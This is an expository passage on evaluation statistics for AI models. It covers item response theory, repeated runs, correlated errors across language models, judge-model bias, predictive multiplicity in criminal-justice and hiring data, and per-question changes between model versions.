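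A system whose ability is one unit above a case's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the case's discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. Solving a case with high discrimination is stronger evidence of ability, so the model gives it more weight. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluation on an explicit theory of capability, points out that two systems with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. Neither the difficulty nor the discrimination of a case varies by system, so the two-parameter model also has no interaction term of the kind defined above.

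### How far to trust the estimates

Psychologists developed these models for exams with many test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of cases and perhaps a few dozen systems. This makes case effects harder to study, because the evidence about a case's difficulty comes from the systems that attempted it, and adding other cases doesn't add to that evidence. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) vary the number of systems, from 25 to 1,000, to study uncertainty about cases, and the number of cases to study uncertainty about the systems' ability.

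Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic case parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated results under three versions of item response theory, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and case estimates when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI systems often don't follow one, since they may bunch into clusters.

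*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a failed two-parameter fit with 15 language models, where at least 200 test-takers are usually recommended. The estimation did not converge and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. That 27-unit spread is absurd, because at a discrimination of 1, a test-taker whose ability is five units above an item's difficulty already succeeds more than 99% of the time. The simpler one-parameter fit did converge, and it preserved the ranking.

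A large panel of models helps, but less than its size would imply if many of the models are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used the results of 1,000 open models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Difficulty estimates from one random half of the models correlated at 0.992 with those from the other half. But the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of model family and size. Closely related models probably ended up in both halves, so the correlation is strong evidence that difficulty is stable for this population of models, but weaker evidence that the same questions would be hard for a differently trained model.

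Some problems can be found before any fitting. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) sorts models and cases by success rate and measures how often the results contradict the order that the one-parameter model implies. It also averages 4p(1 − p), where p is a success rate. This quantity is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 0 when all or none do, so a low average means that the table contains little information about difficulty. This limits research on concentrated errors, because when every system fails a case, the data show only that the case is harder than anything the systems can solve, and any exact difficulty assigned to it comes from the analyst's assumptions.

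### Questions that fail together

Item response theory also assumes local independence, which means that once the model has accounted for ability and difficulty, success on one case does not help predict success on another. Ten questions about the same reading passage can violate this assumption, because a system that misunderstands the passage may miss all ten. Psychometricians call such a violation local dependence.

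Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They tried six ability structures, from a single general ability to a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. Pairs of items stayed correlated even under the best-fitting structure. The remaining correlations did not divide neatly by benchmark, since flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers shuffled items between benchmarks at random. One of the clearest misfits was between items that test instruction-following and items that test reasoning over short stories. The researchers suggest that training practices that improve instruction-following may harm this kind of reasoning.

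Local dependence makes a test less informative than its number of questions suggests. If 100 questions come in groups of ten, and results within a group correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average score is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what independent questions would give. The test is then about as informative as 18 independent questions. Local dependence also makes concentrated errors harder to interpret, since ten dark columns in a heatmap might be ten hard cases or one misunderstood passage counted ten times.

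The models in the *AI Cartography* data are also not independent. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mergers of a few base models, so agreement among hundreds of them on which cases are hard is much weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent systems.

### Concentration curves and the single-run trap

A concentration curve shows how unevenly one system's errors are spread across cases. The analyst sorts the cases from most errors to fewest and plots the running share of errors against the running share of cases. The curve gives memorable results such as "20% of cases account for all the errors". Economists draw similar curves for income and summarise them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it.

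With one run per case, that sentence can be true of a system whose errors don't concentrate at all. Suppose a system fails every case with probability 0.2, independently each time. After one pass over 1,000 cases, about 200 have one failure and the rest have none, so 20% of the cases carry every error. A system that always fails the same 200 cases produces the same curve. Repeated runs separate the two:

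| Runs per case | Share of errors in the worst 20% of cases, if every case fails with probability 0.2 | Share if the same 20% of cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 46% | 100% |
| 10 | 38% | 100% |
| 100 | 26% | 100% |
| No limit | 20% | 100% |

Even after ten runs, luck alone makes the worst fifth of the cases look almost twice as bad as they are. The Gini coefficient is also misleading, because after a single run it equals the accuracy, which is 0.8 for any system that fails 20% of cases. Criminologists face a similar problem when a city has fewer robberies than addresses. One of their corrections compares the Lorenz curve with the most even spread possible for that number of events. For single-run failures, the corrected coefficient is always 0, so the correction removes false concentration but would also hide real concentration.

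The remedy is to run each case several times and subtract the variation that chance would produce. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives the formula. If p̂ is the observed failure rate of a case over R runs, then

true variance between cases = observed variance of p̂ − w / R

where w is the average of [R / (R − 1)] × p̂(1 − p̂) over all cases, an estimate of the noise in a single run. With one run, R − 1 is zero and nobody can calculate w.

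For example, suppose a system is run ten times on each case, its mean failure rate is 0.2, and the observed failure rates p̂ have a variance of 0.09 between cases. The average of p̂² is 0.09 + 0.2² = 0.13, so the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.2 − 0.13 = 0.07. Multiplying by 10/9 gives the within-case variance, w = 0.078, and dividing that by ten runs gives 0.008. The true variance between cases is about 0.090 − 0.008 = 0.082. With a mean of 0.2, this variance can be at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which occurs when 20% of cases always fail and the rest never do. The system is at 51% of that maximum, roughly halfway between failures spread evenly across cases and failures confined to cases that always fail.

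The 51% is also the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two runs of the same case. If this system ran twice on every case, both runs would fail on about 12% of cases (0.2² + 0.082). That figure would be 4% if every case had the same chance of failing, and 20% if the same cases failed every time.

Real figures can be higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* ran 16 language models five times on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coders, and found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs, pass or fail, for about 80% of the problems. These figures come from one benchmark and a setting that kept the models' answers fairly consistent. More randomness in the answers would lower them. The figures also assume the runs are independent. If a provider stored an answer and returned it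 again, a chance failure would look like a permanent one.

An intraclass correlation from one system's runs combines the effect of the case with the interaction between case and system. Separating them requires repeated runs from several systems on the same cases, or a measure of how much two systems' failures overlap.

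## Whether different models fail on the same cases

Two models can fail on the same case without making the same mistake. Suppose a treaty dates from 1815. If one model gives 1648 and the other gives 1713, anyone who asked both would see that the answers differ. If both give 1713, the second answer seems to confirm the first. Researchers therefore measure both how often models fail together and how often their wrong answers match when they do.

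### From shared failures to shared answers

A standard measure of shared failure came from vision research. *Beyond accuracy* introduced error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two raters, to the record of which cases each system got right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is the share of cases that both systems get right or both get wrong. Suppose System A is right on 80% of cases and System B on 90%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. If they actually agree on 86%, κ is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46. The extra 12 points split evenly between cases both get right and cases both get wrong, so both fail on 8% of cases instead of the expected 2%.

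A fails on eight of every ten cases that B fails on, yet κ is only a moderate 0.46. A makes twice as many errors as B, so it must fail on some cases that B gets right, and κ would reach only 0.62 even if A failed on every case that B fails on.

In *Beyond accuracy*, two image classifiers with quite different designs had a κ of 0.71 with each other on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The κ was 0.33 between people and about 0.07 between the networks and people. The pictures that fooled one network usually fooled the other, but they had little relation to the pictures that fooled people.

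Error consistency ignores what the systems actually answered, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this for multiple-choice questions with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It keeps the kappa formula but redefines both terms:

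observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

chance agreement = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over the options. The observed term is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The chance term assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

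Comparing probabilities prevents a small difference between models from looking like a complete disagreement. If one model assigns two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another assigns them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. When the probabilities aren't available, the analyst can give the chosen option a probability of 1.

A simpler alternative is the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, which is the share of joint failures in which they choose the same wrong answer. The table applies all three measures to Systems A and B, which both fail on 8% of the questions, assuming four options per question.

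| When both are wrong | Agreement when both wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always choose the same option | 100% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| They choose among the wrong options at random | 33% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| They never choose the same option | 0% | 0.46 | 0.20 |

CAPA stays above zero in the last row because A and B are still right together more often than chance predicts. Agreement when both are wrong has the opposite limitation, since it doesn't measure how often the models fail together. Two models that failed together on only one question in a thousand would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer to it.

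### Hundreds of models, compared in pairs

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. The Open LLM Leaderboard data included 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, included 71 models' answers to the four-option questions of the MMLU knowledge test.

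On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate. One HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but a match that close suggests a common origin.

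They also had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two typical models from different companies. This figure is harder to interpret because every model's error is measured against the same human rating, so one unusual rating pushes all the models' errors on that combination in the same direction.

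Random choice is also a weak baseline for multiple-choice questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models also favor some letters over others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that two OpenAI models chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after he shuffled the answers. His baseline for comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models therefore preserves how often each model wrongly chose each letter. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, against a baseline of 27% to 38%. The sample was only 46 science questions, and each pair failed just 12 to 15 of them together. For the largest Claude model, the excess over the baseline could be due to chance.

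Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models five times on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Agreement beyond that estimate averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap.

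That is far less than the raw rates suggest, but the correction may remove too much. If all 38 models had learned the same misconception, the baseline would treat it as a property of the question. The correction also still counts questions that are hard for every model as overlap, because the expected rate of joint failure comes from each model's overall error rate.

More recent models show the same pattern in a narrow field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Their accuracies ranged from 58% to 91%. All 15 models got the same 95 questions right and the same five wrong. If their accuracies had been the same but their errors independent, all 15 would have answered only about three questions correctly, and there would almost never have been a question that all of them failed.

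Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the pairwise figures. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, two failing models picked at random would agree less often, about 77% of the time.

The same caution applies more strongly to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and describes the models as effectively one oracle with noise. But as the Fragile Families arithmetic showed, the errors of two forecasters with unrelated information can still correlate at 0.75, because both miss the same surprises. The paper also cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

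### Why more accurate models share more errors

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most often when both were wrong. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6, though the architecture figure may partly reflect the many modified copies on that leaderboard. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts 52% agreement if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above.

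Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after accounting for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce.

This might happen even if better models had nothing new in common. As models improve, they stop failing on ordinary questions, and the questions they still fail may be flawed. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on five. Every model gives the true answer to those five and is marked wrong. On the other 95, the models fail independently and choose among the wrong options at random.

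| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the 95 sound questions | 40% | 5% |
| Questions that both fail | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of those with a faulty key | 25% | 95% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 50% | 97% |

Both measures rise steeply, although the models haven't become alike in any way that matters. Valid but very hard questions would raise κ in the same way.

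Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Questions with a wrong key would look hard because strong models fail them, so the result counts against both versions of the argument. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. That rules out a bad key as the main cause for small models, but it is little evidence about the strongest ones, because the table shows that if 5% of questions are faulty, they are enough to produce nearly all of the joint failures.

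*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models more directly by testing them as judges that pick the better of two answers. On the RewardBench benchmark, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) from different companies. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If faulty labels were the main cause of the frontier models' shared errors, open-weight models should have shared more of those errors, though a difference in error rates would lower the correlation somewhat.

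On a second benchmark, the frontier judges were hardly more accurate than the open-weight ones. The correlation between judges' errors was still 0.29 higher among the GPT, Claude and Grok judges than among the open-weight judges, so the overlap among these three families on this benchmark can't be explained simply by their having few errors left. The Gemini judges showed no such difference, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

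Shared training data is the obvious possible explanation for shared errors. Companies train their models on much the same public text, and two models trained on the same false claim may both repeat it. All the image networks in *Beyond accuracy* were trained on the same collection of pictures, ImageNet, which would explain why their errors resembled one another's and not people's. But they also shared a training objective and a general type of architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture, and found that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse, which suggests that the data or the training method is responsible. None of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else fixed, as a proper test would require.

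In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Such transcripts are almost absent from the internet, so the models could hardly have seen the task in training. The models' ratings were more similar to one another than to those of trained human observers. Hardy and Kim therefore attribute the similarity to general habits acquired in shared pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, rather than to copied ratings.

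Their variance decomposition supports this less clearly than they suggest. It measures error against how much each class's pupils went on to learn. Factors common to all models (the lesson, the aspect of teaching and the combination of the two) account for about 14% of the variation in squared error. The largest shares come from interactions between particular models and particular lessons, and from unexplained variation. The shared part grows when the decomposition keeps the direction of the error, so the models seem to agree more on whether a lesson deserves a higher or lower rating than on how much higher or lower.

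A different kind of test found little shared structure. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reasoned that if several questions require the same knowledge, a model should tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one small model. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every position. The remaining structure was marginal, and he traced it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

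This is compatible with the high overlap found elsewhere. Ali's method uses correlations between questions, which drop each question's average difficulty. A question that nearly every model fails therefore adds almost nothing to his result but a lot to error overlap. Together, the studies are consistent with models failing on the same cases mostly because those cases are hard for all of them, and less because of family resemblances. In the variance decomposition, that is a case effect. It doesn't establish whether the cases are hard in themselves or hard for any model trained on the same text.

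### Voting and averaging

If the 15 models in the Colombian law test had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, which is better than the average model (74.6%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as stronger ones, so a vote among the best four might have done better.

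They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This doesn't follow, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often a large group of them will all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in the other, or about 3% of each. A statistical model that fitted one common factor to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer shared failures. The gap remained when only one model from each provider was included. A few questions that every model gets wrong barely affect the correlation between two models, but they limit the accuracy of any method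 that selects among the models' answers. With so few shared failures, the size of the gap is uncertain, and a handful of faulty questions could account for much of it.

Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. In the Fermi experiments, averaging 15 models with independent biases should have reduced the bias by a factor of almost four, but on the main set of questions it didn't reduce the bias. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so choosing models from different families would not have helped.

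The earlier adjustment for related test questions also works for a panel of n judges whose errors all correlate at r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The errors of the six frontier judges on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes the six worth about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that figure above 2.3 (1 / 0.44). An open-weight judge whose errors correlate at only 0.07 with theirs might contribute more than another frontier judge, despite being less accurate.

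Requiring all the models to agree isn't a reliable safeguard either. Hardy and Kim kept only the lessons that three models rated the same, and these ratings often tracked pupils' learning less well than single models' ratings did.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models whose failures are more independent. They measured how much a file compressor could shrink two models' answers to open-ended prompts when it processed them together, since answers with more patterns in common shrink more. Pairs whose answers had less in common shared fewer failures on the ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, so the method is a weak guide to any particular pair.

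### When one model grades another

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose that System B, which is right on 90% of questions, grades System A, which is right on 80%, by marking an answer correct whenever it matches B's. If the systems fail independently and pick wrong options at random, their answers match on about 73% of the questions, so A's score is too low. If both fail on the same 8% of questions and always choose the same wrong option, their answers match on 86%, so A's score is too high.

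Kim and colleagues found that, on both leaderboards, judge models inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They scored more accurate models too low because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested judges in a more realistic setting. Nine judges read free-text answers from 39 models and decided whether each was correct, with no answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Excluding a judge from grading its own answers is therefore not enough to make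 it impartial.

Goel and colleagues also studied stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones. In 12 such pairings on 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from those of the weaker one. The study could not show that the difference caused the improvement, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

### People whom every system rejects

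If different models fail on the same cases, a person wrongly turned down for a job or a loan by one model is likely to be turned down by others. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* examined systems already in use and found in several settings that people tended to get the same result from all of them. Improvements to individual systems mostly did not reduce this tendency. In dermatology, the researchers compared cases that two doctors both diagnosed correctly, both misdiagnosed, or disagreed on. The doctors' errors partly predicted the pattern of results across the models, so the difficulty of the cases explains some of the shared outcomes but not all.

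Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with their resume ratings. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview, because all the firms would interview the same people.

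The simulation shows how much the models agree, but an applicant whom they all reject was not necessarily rejected in error. Twenty perfect judges would also reject the same three quarters of applicants every time. Only a comparison with applicants' real suitability can show whether the models are wrong about the people they all reject.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had many offers to choose from. Human ratings of the people hired were lowest in that case and highest when each firm used one of the newest models. The newest models' errors overlapped more than those of models chosen at random, which suggests that accuracy mattered more to firms than diversity. Sending 30 applications instead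 of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

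## When the choice of model decides who is misjudged

Two models can err on the same cases far more often than chance predicts and still disagree about many people. Multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but decide differently about the same individuals. If one such model labels a prisoner high-risk and another labels him low-risk, his parole may depend on which one the authorities happened to buy. He could not challenge the choice by comparing the models' average accuracy, because it is about the same for both.

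### Ambiguity and discrepancy

In its extreme form, multiplicity leaves no hard cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four linear models, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, tie for the highest accuracy any linear model can reach.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Error rate |
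|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | 25% |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | right | 25% |
| Model C | right | wrong | right | right | 25% |
| Model D | wrong | right | right | right | 25% |

Every model has the same error rate, and each group is misjudged by exactly one model in four. The case effects and system effects are therefore all zero, and all the variation in error comes from the interaction between case and system.

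To measure multiplicity in real data, Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model h₀ and consider every model h of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. They define two quantities over n people:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the two models' predictions for person i differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would reverse the prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single competing model would reverse the prediction. In the four-group example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

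On COMPAS, a widely used set of records on US defendants, the best linear model predicted rearrest with an error rate of 32.7%. For 44% of defendants, at least one competing model with up to one percentage point more error gave a different prediction, a measure called ambiguity. Switching to any single one of these competitors changed at most 17% of predictions, a measure called discrepancy. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight criminal justice data sets. In the data on violent reoffending, it was 73% for African-American defendants and 37% for white defendants.

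These figures depend on how thoroughly one searches for competing models. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 models with standard software, ambiguity on COMPAS fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. The 44% therefore describes models that someone could build, while the 10% is closer to what a developer would come across in practice. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that ambiguity and discrepancy also vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models count as equally good.

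The COMPAS result looks like strong evidence against shared errors, but the same numbers can be used to calculate the overlap. When the outcome is yes or no, two models that disagree about a person can't both be wrong, so

share both misjudge = (first error rate + second error rate − disagreement) / 2

The competitor that disagreed most with the baseline reversed 16.8% of its predictions and had an error rate of 33.6%, compared with the baseline's 32.7%. The two models were wrong about the same (32.7 + 33.6 − 16.8) / 2 = 24.8% of people, whereas the overlap would have been 11% if their errors had been independent. Even a model selected for disagreeing as much as possible repeated three-quarters of the baseline's errors, and the proportion was slightly higher on held-out data.

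The formula also limits how severe multiplicity can get. The share of people on whom two models disagree can't exceed the sum of the models' error rates, so with a baseline error rate of 5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy can't exceed 11%.

### Retraining the same method

A person's prediction can also change when the developer keeps the method and only the training data vary a little. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained about 100 copies of a model, each on a random resample of the same training data, and compared their predictions for the same test cases. They measured self-consistency, the chance that two of these copies agree about a case:

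self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of copies, of which B₀ predict no and B₁ predict yes. The score is 1 if all the copies agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7, so at least about 18% of the copies predicted differently from the majority in each of those cases. Nearly a quarter of the cases scored close to 0.5, so the prediction for those defendants was effectively a coin toss.

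If the copies split evenly on a defendant, half of them are wrong, whatever the defendant goes on to do. These defendants are hard cases, with an error rate well above average, but chance determines which of them a given copy misjudges. Unlike the dark columns in the Fragile Families heatmaps, these cases can be found in advance, because self-consistency can be measured without knowing the outcome.

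Cooper and colleagues built an ensemble that declines to decide when self-consistency is below 0.75. On Adult, a data set for predicting income, the error rate was close to 40% on the cases it declined and 8% on the rest, compared with 17% for single models on all cases. But on COMPAS, the same rule would leave almost half of the cases undecided. High self-consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since all the copies may agree on a wrong answer.

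These studies belong to an older line of research on small statistical models. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called underspecification. Training can have several solutions with about the same error, and the data don't determine which one the developer gets. Training a large language model 100 times would be too expensive, so recent work varies what users can change, such as the model, the prompt or the version.

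### 880 raters and 189 interviews

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* is the largest of these tests with language models. It combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, each of which scored the same 189 interviews. A score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen for depression. The study judged the raters against the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire.

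No participant got the same decision from all 880 raters. Only 540 of the raters ranked participants reasonably well, with an AUC of at least 0.70. AUC is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen participant who screened positive on the questionnaire higher than one who didn't. Two random raters from this group of 540 made opposite decisions for 40% of participants. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in symptom scores, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%.

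Those percentages describe variation in ratings, not variation in error. If every rater gave every participant a score of 8, the ratings wouldn't vary but the errors would, and all of that variation would come from the participants. If each rater instead gave the questionnaire score plus a fixed number of points of its own, the participants could account for most of the variation in ratings and none of the variation in error. The 30.0% and 10.5% therefore don't contradict the finding that error depends mostly on the case.

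The screening decisions do allow a comparison of errors. Many raters disagreed because some scored everyone higher than others did. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). But of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. In an exploratory analysis, the study used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right proportion of people. The table's first two rows give the published results for the remaining participants, and the last two are derived from them.

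| | Original threshold | Reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate of one rater | 39% | 25% |
| Two raters decide differently | 40% | 20% |
| Both raters are wrong | 19% | 15% |
| Both would be wrong if errors were independent | 15% | 6% |

With the original thresholds, different raters misjudged mostly different people, and the overlap was only slightly above chance. Resetting the thresholds removed 14 percentage points of error from the average rater. Ten of those points were errors that the other rater in a pair didn't make, and four were errors that both made. The remaining errors were more concentrated on the same people, with both raters in a pair misjudging the same person more than twice as often as chance predicts. Much of the apparent dependence on the rater therefore came from the thresholds and could be corrected.

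After the correction, about one participant in five still got opposite decisions from different raters. Moving a threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them. When every rater had to select the same number of participants, 30% of one rater's selections were missing from another's.

Some of the 880 raters were unusual, such as models prompted to answer as the participant, but 44 more conventional raters still disagreed about 31% of participants. The 40% disagreement also recurred in 86 new interviews. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and no model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

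### Cases that get worse as the average rises

Frontier models do show something similar when a company replaces one version with the next. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) reports that average accuracy on 26 questions about physics graphs rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5. But on one question, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs in the answer choices.

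A decline on a single question could be a fluke. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for such declines systematically by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions). They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They also shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no question met this standard, so chance explains very little of what they found.

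| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

They also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes nine comparisons. The average score rose in six of them, but in each of those six the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by less than two points on IFBench, yet performance reliably rose or fell on a fifth of the questions. Someone who relied on the questions where it fell would have got worse results by upgrading.

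These changes are interactions in the strict sense, and running each question only once would have been a poor way to find them. Xu and Wu picked one run of each question at random and found 175 changes from right to wrong across the nine comparisons. Only 87 were on questions that had reliably got worse, and eight were on questions that had reliably improved. More than half of the real declines did not show up in the single runs.

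Across the nine comparisons, success rates differed by no more than 20 points on 69% of questions, with 95% confidence, and changed reliably on 17%. The share that changes may well be lower on ordinary benchmarks, since Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' success rates had room to rise or fall. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only 2 of 30 sampled questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models.

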